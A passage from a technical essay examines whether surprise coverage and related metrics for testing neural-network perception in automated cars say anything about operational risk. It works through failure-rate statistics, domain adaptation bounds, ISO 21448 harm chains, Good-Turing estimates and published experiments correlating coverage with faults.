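Here wₖ is the share of operational inputs of kind k, and pₖ is the chance that the perception module makes a hazardous error on such an input. The last factor, sₖ, is the average severity of the harm that follows such an error, counting the many errors that cause no harm as zero. The kinds can be types of scene or the intervals of distance that a tester uses for surprise coverage.

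### The factors that coverage leaves out

A tester computes surprise coverage from only the surprise of each test image. The calculation doesn't use the number of operational inputs in each interval (w), the correctness of the network's answers (p), or the consequences of an error on the road (s). Two cars can therefore have identical coverage even if one is a hundred times as dangerous as the other.

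Coverage would still limit the risk under some strong assumptions. Suppose the network treats all images in an interval alike, so that if it handles one correctly it handles them all correctly, and suppose the tester has checked that every test image passes. Failures can then occur only where there are no tests:

chance of failure ≤ (operational share of the uncovered intervals) + (operational share beyond the upper limit)

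The coverage percentage would give this figure only if every interval also contained the same share of operational inputs and no operational input lay beyond the limit. Coverage of 95% would then mean that at most 5% of inputs can fail.

Distance intervals of equal width are unlikely to contain equal shares of operational driving, because most ordinary driving probably falls into a few intervals close to the training data. A tester could fix this by placing the boundaries so that each interval contains the same share of operational recordings. The assumption that the network treats all images in an interval alike is harder to satisfy, since fog and a tilted camera can put images in the same interval, and the network may handle only one of these conditions.

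### An example with five intervals

This example uses a hypothetical pedestrian detector and divides the distance of inputs from its training data into five intervals. It treats every failure as equally severe to keep the arithmetic simple, so only each interval's share of inputs and its failure rate matter.

| Interval | Operational share | Failure rate | Failures per operational input |
|---|---|---|---|
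| 1 (nearest) | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 0.00018 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.001 | 0.00007 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00010 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| 5 (farthest) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00010 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00054 |

The failure rate is 500 times as high in the farthest interval as in the nearest, so distance predicts failure very well here. But a third of all failures occur in the nearest interval, because it contains 90% of the inputs. Removing every failure in the farthest interval would reduce the total by less than a fifth.

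Five test images, one per interval, give 100% coverage. The chance that the detector passes all five is 0.9998 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. A detector with three times the failure rate in every interval would still pass all five 67% of the time, so passing hardly distinguishes the two detectors.

### What tests without failure can show

If a detector fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to show with confidence α that the rate is below p therefore needs at least

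n = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p)

tests without a failure. For small p this is almost exactly −ln(1 − α) / p, the formula for failure-free driving hours with tests in place of hours. With 95% confidence and a rate of 0.0002, n is about 15,000. The rates in the other four intervals require about 3,000, 600, 300 and 29 tests. A single passed test, which is all that coverage asks for, shows only that the failure rate in that interval is below 95%.

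To have a good chance of passing, the detector must also have a true failure rate well below the rate the tester wants to show. A detector that fails on 0.0001 of inputs, half the permitted rate, would pass 15,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.000007. Testing interval by interval also lowers the overall confidence. If each of five independent results holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that all five hold is only 0.95⁵, or 77%.

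All of this assumes that the tests are independent, which frames of video are not. At 30 frames a second, 15,000 frames last just over eight minutes. Suppose each encounter with a pedestrian lasts three seconds, and the detector either finds the pedestrian in all 90 frames or misses her in all of them. The recording then contains only about 167 independent tests. Passing them all shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.018, about ninety times the 0.0002 that the tester wanted. Real detectors fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so a cautious tester would count encounters instead of frames, and perhaps count several encounters on one street under the same low sun as a single test.

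### Weighting failure rates by operation

The most direct way to connect distance with risk is to estimate a failure rate for each interval and weight it by the interval's operational share:

estimated failure rate = Σ wₖ × fₖ / nₖ

where fₖ is the number of failures among nₖ tests in interval k. Without the weights, a test set designed for coverage gives a badly distorted result. If a tester filled the five intervals with equal numbers of images, the expected failure rate over the whole set would be 2.3%, or 43 times the operational rate. A test set taken only from the nearest interval would err in the other direction, with an expected rate of 0.02% against the true 0.054%.

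Surprise can be computed without labels, so testers can estimate the shares wₖ from large amounts of unlabelled driving data. They need to label only enough images in each interval to estimate its failure rate. With a rate for each interval, they can also recalculate the total failure rate when conditions change the shares, which they could not do from a single overall rate. Suppose winter raises the share of the farthest interval from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers the share of the nearest by the same amount. The total failure rate then rises from 0.00054 to about 0.0014.

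The estimate depends on knowing the operational distribution, both across the intervals and within them. Among 10,000 independent recordings, about ten would fall into the farthest interval, though by chance the count would often be seven or thirteen. Within an interval, the test images must also match the mix of conditions on the road. If they all show fog but the car mostly drives in low sun, the test measures the failure rate in fog.

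Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses the same weighting in his acceptance criterion. A machine-learned function is acceptably safe if it has a high enough probability of meeting its guarantees, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the operational design domain. He adds that nobody can perfectly characterise this distribution for automated driving. Testers therefore substitute a measured failure rate, which treats all inputs as equally likely. Burton concludes that such measurements will typically not be enough, and that developers also need evidence about what causes the network's errors. His guarantees can include a limit on successive errors, which suits video better than an average over frames.

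### Operational profiles

Software engineers have long described the expected use of a program by an operational profile, a probability distribution over its inputs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea to neural networks. They cut the input space into many small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

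where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, λᵢ is the chance that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the overall chance of misclassification. Because both factors are estimates, they also compute a variance V and an upper limit,

upper limit = E[λ] + z × √V[λ]

where E[λ] is the estimated mean and z depends on the desired confidence (1.96 for 97.5%).

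Zhao and colleagues estimate the profile with kernel density estimation, the method behind likelihood-based surprise, but apply it to the inputs themselves instead of activation traces. Their sum gives little weight to an input from a sparse region because the car will seldom meet it, whereas surprise coverage counts an interval far from the training data as much as one close to it.

The cells must be small enough for all inputs in a cell to have the same true label. Zhao and colleagues therefore make each cell smaller than the shortest distance they find between two examples with different labels. They then sample inputs within the cell and count how many the network gets wrong. They also assume, among other things, that the data represent the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They concede that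 independence is hard to justify, and that developers often collect balanced training data, which doesn't represent actual use. In that case, they suggest fitting the profile to unlabelled operational data.

Zhao and colleagues' first experiment used points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. Their model estimated a misclassification rate of 0.49%, with an upper limit only slightly higher, but the network's error on its test set was 1.8%. If the test points came from the same profile, the two figures estimate the same quantity and should be close. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the network's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. Their treatment of cells with no labelled data may also explain it. They take the network's majority answer in such a cell as the truth, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell is counted as right.

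The method needed much more computation for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues compressed the small photographs of CIFAR-10 to 16 numbers each and evaluated only the 23,000 most probable cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, this would take about 43 hours on one machine. The estimated misclassification rate was 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. They gave no upper limit because they left out the variance.

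When evaluating every cell is impractical, they propose evaluating the most probable ones until these account for, say, 99% of the profile, and counting every input in the rest as a failure. But the estimate then cannot fall below 1%, which is about 18 times the total in the five-interval example. The skipped cells are the rare ones, and some probably contain the unusual scenes that would increase a test set's surprise coverage.

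*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes testing that tries to find many errors from testing that estimates how reliable a system is. It classes existing methods that use the data distribution to guide tests as error-finding. A tester may find many faults by searching unusual inputs, but can't calculate a failure rate from the number found.

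Dong and colleagues also state that the definition of λ treats successive inputs as independent. On video, λ may still be correct, but like any average over frames it does not show long runs of misses. Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames have the same λ of 1%. If one detector's misses are independent, its chance of 30 misses in a row from a given frame is 10⁻⁶⁰. If the other has a 95% chance of missing the pedestrian in the next frame after each miss, its chance of 30 in a row is 0.01 × 0.95²⁹, or about one in 440.

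### The domain adaptation bound

Learning theory has a result that links error on training data to error somewhere else through a distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that choose between two labels. In the terms used here, for every classifier h in a class H,

e_op(h) ≤ e_train(h) + ½ d + J

where e_op is the error rate on the operational distribution and e_train the error rate on the training distribution. The distance d depends on pairs of classifiers in H. For each pair, take the difference between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on operational inputs; d is twice the largest such difference. J is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in H can reach.

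Suppose two classifiers disagree on 2% of training images and 12% of operational images, and no other pair has a larger difference between the two rates. Then ½ d is 0.10. If the detector's error on the training distribution is 0.0002, the bound on its operational error is 0.1002 + J, which is about 500 times the training error even if J is zero. The operational error could therefore be much higher than the training error, but the bound doesn't imply that it will be.

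Like surprise, d requires no labels. A tester can approximate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell training images from operational ones. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the distance. But this distance compares two whole distributions, and the formula includes neither the surprise of a single test image nor the number of intervals the tests have reached.

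J is harder to deal with because measuring it requires labelled operational images. If dense fog hides pedestrians from every classifier, J is large, and low training error does not guarantee low error in operation. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists such a nonestimable term as an inevitable part of these bounds, and *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) describes it as unobservable.

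A small distance can't make up for a large J. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which training points, all labelled 0, alternate along a line with operational points, all labelled 1. Each classifier sets a threshold and assigns 1 to every point on its left and 0 to the rest. With 1,000 points of each type and an operational point at the left end, d is only 0.002. But any threshold that classifies every training point correctly mislabels at least 999 operational points, even though each is right next to a training point.

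The example shows that a guarantee needs a further assumption about how labels vary with distance. It does not show that distance is useless on roads, because real images are unlikely to alternate like this. The same difficulty arises for kinds of input that are missing from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two operational distributions may agree with everything in the training data and require opposite answers on the new inputs, so no method that learns only from the training data can guarantee low error on both.

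With stronger assumptions, some guarantees extend beyond the training data. The 2019 work on relaxed alignment assumes that the network's internal representation changes smoothly with the input, and that the inputs of each class form connected regions well separated from those of other classes. It can then guarantee correct answers for a fraction of the operational inputs, including some in regions where the training distribution has no density. Under such assumptions, a short distance from a correctly labelled example would be evidence that the network's answer is correct. The assumptions are hard to meet when a pedestrian is half hidden behind a parked van, because images with and without her may differ by only a few pixels.

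There is also a statistical obstacle. When a tester estimates d from m unlabelled images of each distribution, the bound gains a term for sampling error:

4 × √((2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. With v = 1,000, which is very low for a neural network, δ = 0.05 and a million images from each distribution, the term is 0.68, which is far too large to support a failure rate of 0.0002.

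The formula also requires the images to be independent. If the million frames came from 1,000 short clips and each clip counted as only one independent image, the term would be about 16, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

### From tolerable harm to a target for perception

Failure rates still have to be connected to injuries. The example in an annex to ISO 21448 does this by multiplying the rate of one hazardous behaviour by three probabilities. Putze and colleagues propose a more general form, which begins with the triggering condition T and follows the chain through a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E to a harm H:

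P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The sum runs over all identified combinations of T, B and E that can lead to the harm, and the vertical bar means "given". Multiplying each term by the probability of a certain severity, given everything before it, turns the sum into a limit on, for example, serious injuries. The sum is an upper limit because two combinations may occur together, and it then counts their overlap twice.

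Putze and colleagues use the example of ice plates on a truck's roof to show why a sum is needed. An automated car may fail to detect the ice and follow too closely, so that a falling plate hits it. It may also detect a falling plate but swerve unsuitably. Either chain of events can end in injuries from a collision with the ice, so a test target derived from only one would be too lenient.

They also object that the annex leaves some conditions out of its probabilities. For instance, it conditions the probability of severe harm on whether anyone averts the accident, but not on the preceding behaviour and scene. This matters for a pedestrian detector in low sun because the sun that blinds the camera may also dazzle the driver who is supposed to step in. The probability that the driver brakes in time therefore has to be specific to low sun, not to driving in general. Reichenbächer and colleagues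 report that ISO 21448 itself requires developers to consider a related dependence. A developer who argues that a dangerous scenario is rare must consider whether the triggering condition is especially common in it.

To set a target for perception, the developer has to split P(B | T) once more, into the chance that the detector misses a pedestrian for too long and the chance that the rest of the car fails to compensate. Dong and colleagues describe how to do this for systems with machine-learned parts. A team first searches systematically for hazards by asking what would happen if each function deviated from its intended behavior. It then draws a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and works down from the tolerable rate of system failure to a tolerable failure rate for each component.

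Here is an invented case. The developer tolerates one serious injury in 100 million encounters with pedestrians and allots half of this, 5 × 10⁻⁹, to low sun. Low sun is present in 2% of encounters. If the camera misses the pedestrian, the radar also fails to trigger braking in half the cases. The pedestrian then steps out in 1% of cases, and 20% of those end in serious injury. With q as the tolerable rate of persistent misses in low sun,

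0.02 × q × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁹

so q is 0.00025. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 independent encounters in low sun without a persistent miss. If the radar turns out to be no help at all, q halves and the number of encounters doubles.

The detector's miss rate is only one of the numbers in this calculation. The others generally depend on the system too, so Putze and colleagues want the developer to validate each one or justify not doing so. They do not specify how to obtain these numbers. A developer could use an interval of surprise as the triggering condition T, and its operational share as P(T), but would still have to estimate everything that follows it in the chain. Their inequality also assumes that harm arises only through identified combinations, so it does not limit the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios.

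### Kinds of input not yet seen

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from operation and sorts them into kinds. If f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once, then

estimated chance that the next input is of an unseen kind = f₁ / n

The reasoning is that a kind seen once was very nearly missed, so many such kinds suggest that many others were missed altogether.

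The Good-Turing estimate can show how often operational inputs would fall into intervals that the test images left empty. Suppose 20,000 images, each from a different drive, fill 700 of 1,000 surprise intervals, and 40 of the filled intervals contain exactly one image. Surprise coverage is 70%, and the Good-Turing estimate is 40/20,000, so about 0.2% of operational inputs fall into the 300 empty intervals. A tester who raised coverage to 100% by adding hand-picked images would lose this estimate, because the sample would no longer be random.

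The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind. If the tester used only five wide intervals, each would probably contain many images, and the estimate would be zero. If every image counted as its own kind, every kind would occur once, and the estimate would be 1 however long the testing went on.

The estimate is far too optimistic when it is computed from consecutive video frames. A rare scene that lasts three seconds contributes 90 nearly identical frames, which may all fall into the same interval. Almost no interval then contains exactly one frame, so the estimate drops towards zero even though the car has encountered no more variety. Taking one frame per encounter reduces the problem, but encounters during one drive still share weather, streets and time of day.

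Having seen a kind of input once also doesn't mean that the network handles it well. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to the total probability of operating states that have less data than a minimum set by the tester. In the five-interval example, a developer might require 29 tests in each interval, the number needed to show a failure rate below 10%. Of 10,000 random images, only about ten would fall in the farthest interval, so that interval, which accounts for 0.1% of operation, would count as a blind spot even though it has been covered.

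Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, count kinds of failure instead of kinds of input. They estimate the chance that the next test reveals a failure unlike any found so far. Developers tend to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit because one of many checks may look good by luck. Their method gives an upper limit on this chance that holds at every check simultaneously, with a chosen confidence, so developers can stop whenever the limit is low enough.

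Li and colleagues tried their method on recorded sessions of AI agents that write software, with failures sorted into 538 categories. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A braking function would need a far lower limit and correspondingly more tests. The method also requires independent inputs from the operational distribution. Testers can use another distribution only if they know how much more or less likely it makes each input, and if this ratio has an upper bound. A carmaker that deliberately collects unusual scenes will seldom know that ratio.

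Even a valid estimate may show that most of the risk remains. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of hazardous event, each with a chance of one in 100 million per encounter. Together they occur about once in 1,000 encounters. After 10 million encounters, the developer will have seen only about 10% of the kinds, and repairing all of those would leave about 90% of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have such a long tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios before release may be economically infeasible.

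## Experiments on whether higher coverage finds more faults in image classifiers

Coverage could be a useful guide to testing even though no theorem relates it to risk. If test sets that cover more intervals of surprise also tend to expose more errors, a tester has some reason to prefer them. Researchers have mostly looked for this relationship in image classifiers, because errors are easy to count there.

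### The surprise of an image and the coverage of a set

A network may make more mistakes on surprising images without making more mistakes on test sets with high surprise coverage. The two claims need separate evidence because surprise is measured for a single image and surprise coverage for a whole test set.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested the claim about single images in 2018. They sorted the ordinary test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by surprise and measured a network's accuracy on increasingly large groups, starting once from the least surprising images and once from the most surprising. Accuracy was lower when the group contained more of the surprising images.

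This is only weak evidence about coverage, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are ten intervals of surprise, and the network's error rate rises steadily from 2% in the lowest to 20% in the highest. A tester can label at most ten images.

| Where the ten images come from | Coverage | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| All from the lowest interval | 10% | 0.2 |
| One from each interval | 100% | 1.1 |
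| All from the highest interval | 10% | 2.0 |

Surprise predicts errors well here, but the sets with the fewest and the most expected errors have the same coverage. A tester who wants to find as many errors as possible would choose the most surprising images and get 10% coverage. Randomly drawn sets might still show a weak positive relationship between coverage and errors. Most ordinary images are unsurprising, so a set that covers more intervals probably contains a few more of the rare, difficult ones.

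### Why the test sets must be the same size

In the usual experiment, researchers draw several hundred random test sets for one network, then compute the coverage and count the errors for each set. They then calculate the rank correlation between coverage and errors, which is 1 if the sets fall in the same order by both measures, −1 if the two orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

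All the sets have to be the same size, because larger sets have both more coverage and more errors. If a random image falls into interval k with probability qₖ, a set of N images covers on average

expected coverage = (1 / n) × Σ (1 − (1 − qₖ)ᴺ), summed over k = 1, …, n

where n is the number of intervals. With ten equally likely intervals, ten images cover 65% on average, twenty cover 88% and fifty cover 99.5%. Twenty images also contain twice as many errors as ten, on average. An experiment that mixed sets of different sizes would therefore find a correlation even if coverage had nothing to do with errors. This problem affects any criterion that never falls when the tester adds tests, a property that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues want every coverage criterion to have.

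Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found that adding ordinary images raised k-multisection neuron coverage slightly more than adding the same number of adversarial images. A random half of the CIFAR-10 test images covered 58.53% of the sections of the ResNet-20 network. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%. The increase from adversarial images therefore does not by itself show that the criterion responds to dangerous inputs.

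Chen and colleagues made the same objection to the 2018 results on surprise coverage. The MNIST test set had grown from 10,000 to 15,000 images along with its coverage, so some of the rise may come from size alone. For ordinary software, they cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and test effectiveness after controlling for test suite size.

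### Adversarial images and ordinary errors

Chen and colleagues then ran the experiment with test sets of equal size. They used nine combinations of data and network, six of them image classifiers, and compared five kinds of neuron coverage with the likelihood-based and distance-based forms of surprise coverage. For each combination and each attack, they drew 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 images). The size made no obvious difference to the results.

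The proportion of adversarial images in each set was random. One set might contain 5% and the next 90%, so the number of errors varied greatly between sets. In a second series, Chen and colleagues drew sets from the ordinary test images only. The table gives their results for the image classifiers with sets of 1,000. Ranges cover the four attacks they used, and "LSC" and "DSC" stand for likelihood-based and distance-based surprise coverage.

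| Network and images | LSC and share of adversarial images | DSC and share of adversarial images | LSC and errors, ordinary images only | DSC and errors, ordinary images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits (MNIST) | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16, ten classes of objects (CIFAR-10) | −0.01 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-20, the same images | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.40 to −0.21 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
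| ResNet-32, a hundred classes (CIFAR-100) | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.74 to −0.69 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| VGG-19, photographs (ImageNet) | −0.03 to 0.19 | −0.20 to −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, the same photographs | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.21 | 0.03 |

On digits, the 2018 claim holds after controlling for set size. Sets with more adversarial images have higher surprise coverage, and the correlation is almost perfect for the likelihood-based form. The relationship is weak or absent for VGG-16 and both ImageNet networks, and negative for CIFAR-100. Neuron coverage did worse overall. Its k-multisection form had a positive correlation of 0.4 or more with the share of adversarial images in only one of 29 cases, and a negative correlation in 13.

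With ordinary images, the correlations for both forms of surprise coverage were between −0.21 and 0.15. Across all seven criteria and nine combinations, no correlation reached 0.4, and about three quarters were too small to distinguish from chance.

Adversarial images and unaltered images test different things. An adversarial image contains a small change chosen because it causes an error, so a coverage measure that rises with the share of such images may only be detecting the manipulation. Unfamiliar roads and weather can cause errors without any manipulation, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. Carmakers may also have to consider deliberate attacks.

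Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results for ordinary images to the small number of errors, which leaves the sets too similar. That explanation fits LeNet-5, which classifies 98.68% of the digits correctly, so a random set of 1,000 contains about 13 errors, with a standard deviation of about four. It fits ImageNet less well, because VGG-19 gets about 35% of the photographs wrong, yet random sets of 1,000 are still similar, with about 353 errors each and a standard deviation of 15. The lack of variation seems to come from drawing the sets at random, whether errors are rare or common. A tester who assembled very different sets might find a stronger correlation, but the experiment would then depend on how the tester chose them.

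In the same work, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.54 between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial images in a test set. Sign-sign coverage is based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and on whether a change of sign in the first independently changes the sign of the second. They tested one network, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 200 sets of 1,000 images and one attack, only to check whether their findings about neuron coverage extended to a more elaborate criterion. People sometimes quote the figure as evidence that coverage goes down as faults go up, but the experiment did not correlate coverage with the number of faults.

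### How an interval hides what is in it

The values for CIFAR-100 may be negative because the adversarial images all land in the same few intervals. If so, they would not fill new intervals, even though adversarial images are often more surprising than ordinary ones.

Suppose the range of surprise values is divided into 100 intervals. Ordinary images spread evenly over the lower 50, and all adversarial images fall into two intervals near the top. A set of 100 ordinary images covers about 43 intervals on average. A set with 50 ordinary and 50 adversarial images covers about 34, because the adversarial ones fill only two. Replacing half the ordinary images with adversarial ones therefore lowers coverage, even though every adversarial image is more surprising than every ordinary one.

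Chen and colleagues found this kind of crowding with VGG-16. Many adversarial images had higher surprise than the ordinary ones, but their values were so close together that they filled very few intervals. The surprise values of individual images still separated the two groups, but converting them into coverage lost that information. For ResNet-50, the two groups had similar surprise values, so no way of counting intervals could have helped. Chen and colleagues suspect that low accuracy makes this worse, because both kinds of surprise depend on the predicted class, which is often wrong on the harder collections.

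Testers can miss distinct faults in the same way. If a network fails on several images in one interval for different reasons, any one of those images fills the interval, and coverage then gives the tester no reason to look for the other faults.

Changing the upper limit on surprise can even reverse the result. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues set it to the highest surprise of any test image, as the measure's inventors had advised them to. They then lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of the images, which is the kind of filtering the limit is meant for. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, the correlation between likelihood-based coverage and the share of adversarial images fell from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20 and from 0.91 to −0.21 for LeNet-5. Most of the excluded images were probably adversarial, so sets with many adversarial images lost the most coverage.

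### Counting distinct faults

Many errors in a test set may have one cause. If a network confuses a certain style of 4 with a 9, a test set with thirty such digits produces thirty errors but reveals only one problem. It is less useful than a test set that produces ten errors, each from a different problem. Correlating coverage with the raw error count may therefore give a misleading result.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count faults by grouping similar errors and treating each group as one fault, because a neural network has no faulty line of code to point to. They described each misclassified image by 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network already trained on ImageNet, and added the true label and the label the tested network had given. They then compressed these descriptions to fewer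 dimensions and searched for dense clusters, discarding images that belonged to none. This produced between 85 and 187 clusters for each combination of data and network.

To check whether a cluster corresponds to something like a fault, the researchers retrained two CIFAR-10 networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, repeating this separately for each of the ten largest clusters. The original networks had misclassified every clustered image. After retraining, the networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters seem to separate different causes, though imperfectly. Some of the improvement on other clusters may not come from shared causes, since training is partly random and a retrained network would probably classify some of the previously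 misclassified images correctly anyway.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random sets of ordinary test images for each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and correlated several measures with the number of clusters each set reached. One measure was geometric diversity, which doesn't use the tested network at all. It describes the N images of a test set by features from VGG-16, puts these in a matrix V with one row per image, and calculates

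G = det(V × Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with two features each, G is 1 if the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the second image is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first image's direction, G falls to 0.36. If the images are identical, G is 0.

The next table summarises the correlations for four of their six combinations of data and network. Each combination has five set sizes, which gives 20 correlations per measure.

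| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | −0.06 | 0.32 | about 0.1 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | −0.25 | 0.30 | about 0.03 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.29 | about 0.1 |

With 60 sets, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.25 about one time in twenty, so most of the individual correlations for coverage mean little. A few of the published significance values also don't match the correlations beside them. The overall pattern is more informative. For likelihood-based surprise coverage, 18 of the 20 correlations are positive, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues' conclusion that coverage and faults are not correlated is slightly too strong for this criterion. There may be a real relationship, but an average correlation of 0.1 would be far too weak for a tester to rely on, and it is no better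 than the result from counting active neurons.

Geometric diversity did better, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak on the scale that Chen and colleagues use. Geometric diversity may also have had an unfair advantage, because the fault clusters and the diversity score both use features from VGG-16. A set with varied features might therefore reach more clusters of any kind. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by clustering the entire test set, including correct answers, for two of the networks. They found no significant positive correlation between the number of these general clusters that a set reached and the number of faults, which makes an unfair advantage less likely but doesn't rule it out. Like reconstruction error, geometric diversity also has the weakness that it doesn't depend on the network under test.

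### Robustness and retraining

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether coverage correlates with robustness to small changes in an image. They trained 25 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained a separate copy on the images from each attack, making 100 networks in all. They then measured the coverage that the standard test images reached in each network and compared it with two measures of robustness. One, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's output.

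Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29. On CIFAR-10, likelihood-based surprise was also negatively correlated with the CLEVER score. The only positive correlation was a weak one, for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10. These comparisons used the same test images on different networks, so they don't show which of two test sets is better for a given network. A robust network might produce lower coverage because it reacts less to differences between images.

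Developers often retrain a network on the images found in testing, so a high-coverage test set might be valuable even if it doesn't contain more errors. But Dong, Liu and colleagues found no positive correlation, for any criterion, between how much the adversarial images raised coverage and how much retraining on them improved robustness. They suggest that finding a weakness in a network leads to a repair less reliably than finding a bug in ordinary software does, because the retrained network may differ greatly from the original.

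In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added neuron coverage as an objective to attack algorithms that generate test images. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, and their images looked less natural. This is evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal, but it does not directly concern surprise.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo's 2018 paper has the most favourable retraining results for surprise. They took four overlapping parts of the range of surprise values up to the upper limit: the lowest quarter, the lower half, the lower three quarters and the full range. From each part they drew 100 adversarial or otherwise altered images at random and trained an existing network on them for five more passes through the data. They repeated this 20 times and then tested the network on all the altered images of that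 type.

Each of the 23 configurations combined a network, a type of surprise and a method of altering images. The full range gave the best average result in 13 of them, compared with about six expected if the range made no difference, so wider ranges do seem to help. However, the full range was not best in any of the three configurations with a steering network.

Many of the improvements are also tiny. For digits altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack, average accuracy was 92.56% after retraining on images from the full range of likelihood-based surprise and 92.55% after retraining on images from the lower half, while results varied by about 0.7 points between repetitions. The paper emphasises the improvement for digits altered by the one-step attack FGSM, where accuracy was 15.60% after retraining on the lowest quarter of distance-based surprise and 27.69% after retraining on the full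 range. Even then, the network misclassified more than 70% of these images.

Drawing at random from the full range is almost the same as drawing at random from all the altered images, since it excludes only those above the upper limit. The experiment therefore suggests that a developer shouldn't leave out the most surprising images, but it doesn't show that choosing images by surprise works better than choosing them at random. Kim, Feldt and Yoo did not report the surprise coverage of each set of 100 images, so these results don't show whether coverage itself predicted the improvement.

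### What defenders of surprise coverage can answer

Kim, Feldt and Yoo argued that surprise can guide the selection of inputs; they did not claim that a coverage percentage predicts the number of errors in a set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say that they did not study selection. Surprise might therefore help testers decide which images to label first, even if coverage and faults are almost uncorrelated. This would use each image's surprise value directly, without the intervals used to compute coverage.

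Weiss and colleagues searched the papers that had cited the 2018 work by January 2021 and found 15 that used surprise in an experiment. Several of these compared it with newer methods for tasks such as ranking test inputs or choosing images for retraining, and the newer methods did better. Weiss and colleagues answer that surprise was designed to judge whether a test set is adequate, which the newer methods don't attempt. But the correlation studies tested surprise for that purpose and found little support for it. Defending surprise as a way to judge test sets also fits poorly with defending it as a way to select images, because making either defence means giving up the other use.

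The critics may also have used the wrong settings. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer for every network, but the best layer for detecting adversarial images varies with the attack, so another layer might improve some of their weak results. However, they had no published rule for choosing a layer, and a carmaker wouldn't have one either. If a modest change to the upper limit can turn a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one, a developer would have to show that the chosen settings work for its own network. That requires many labelled errors, which the developer could use to measure failure rates directly.

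Defenders could also fairly object that the experiments with ordinary images drew them at random from a standard test set. Almost all of those images resemble the training data, whereas surprise coverage is meant to push testers towards unfamiliar inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used adversarial images partly for this reason, considering them more likely to expose weaknesses than the original test images, but adversarial images are a poor remedy. A better experiment would use unfamiliar images that occur naturally, with test sets of equal size.

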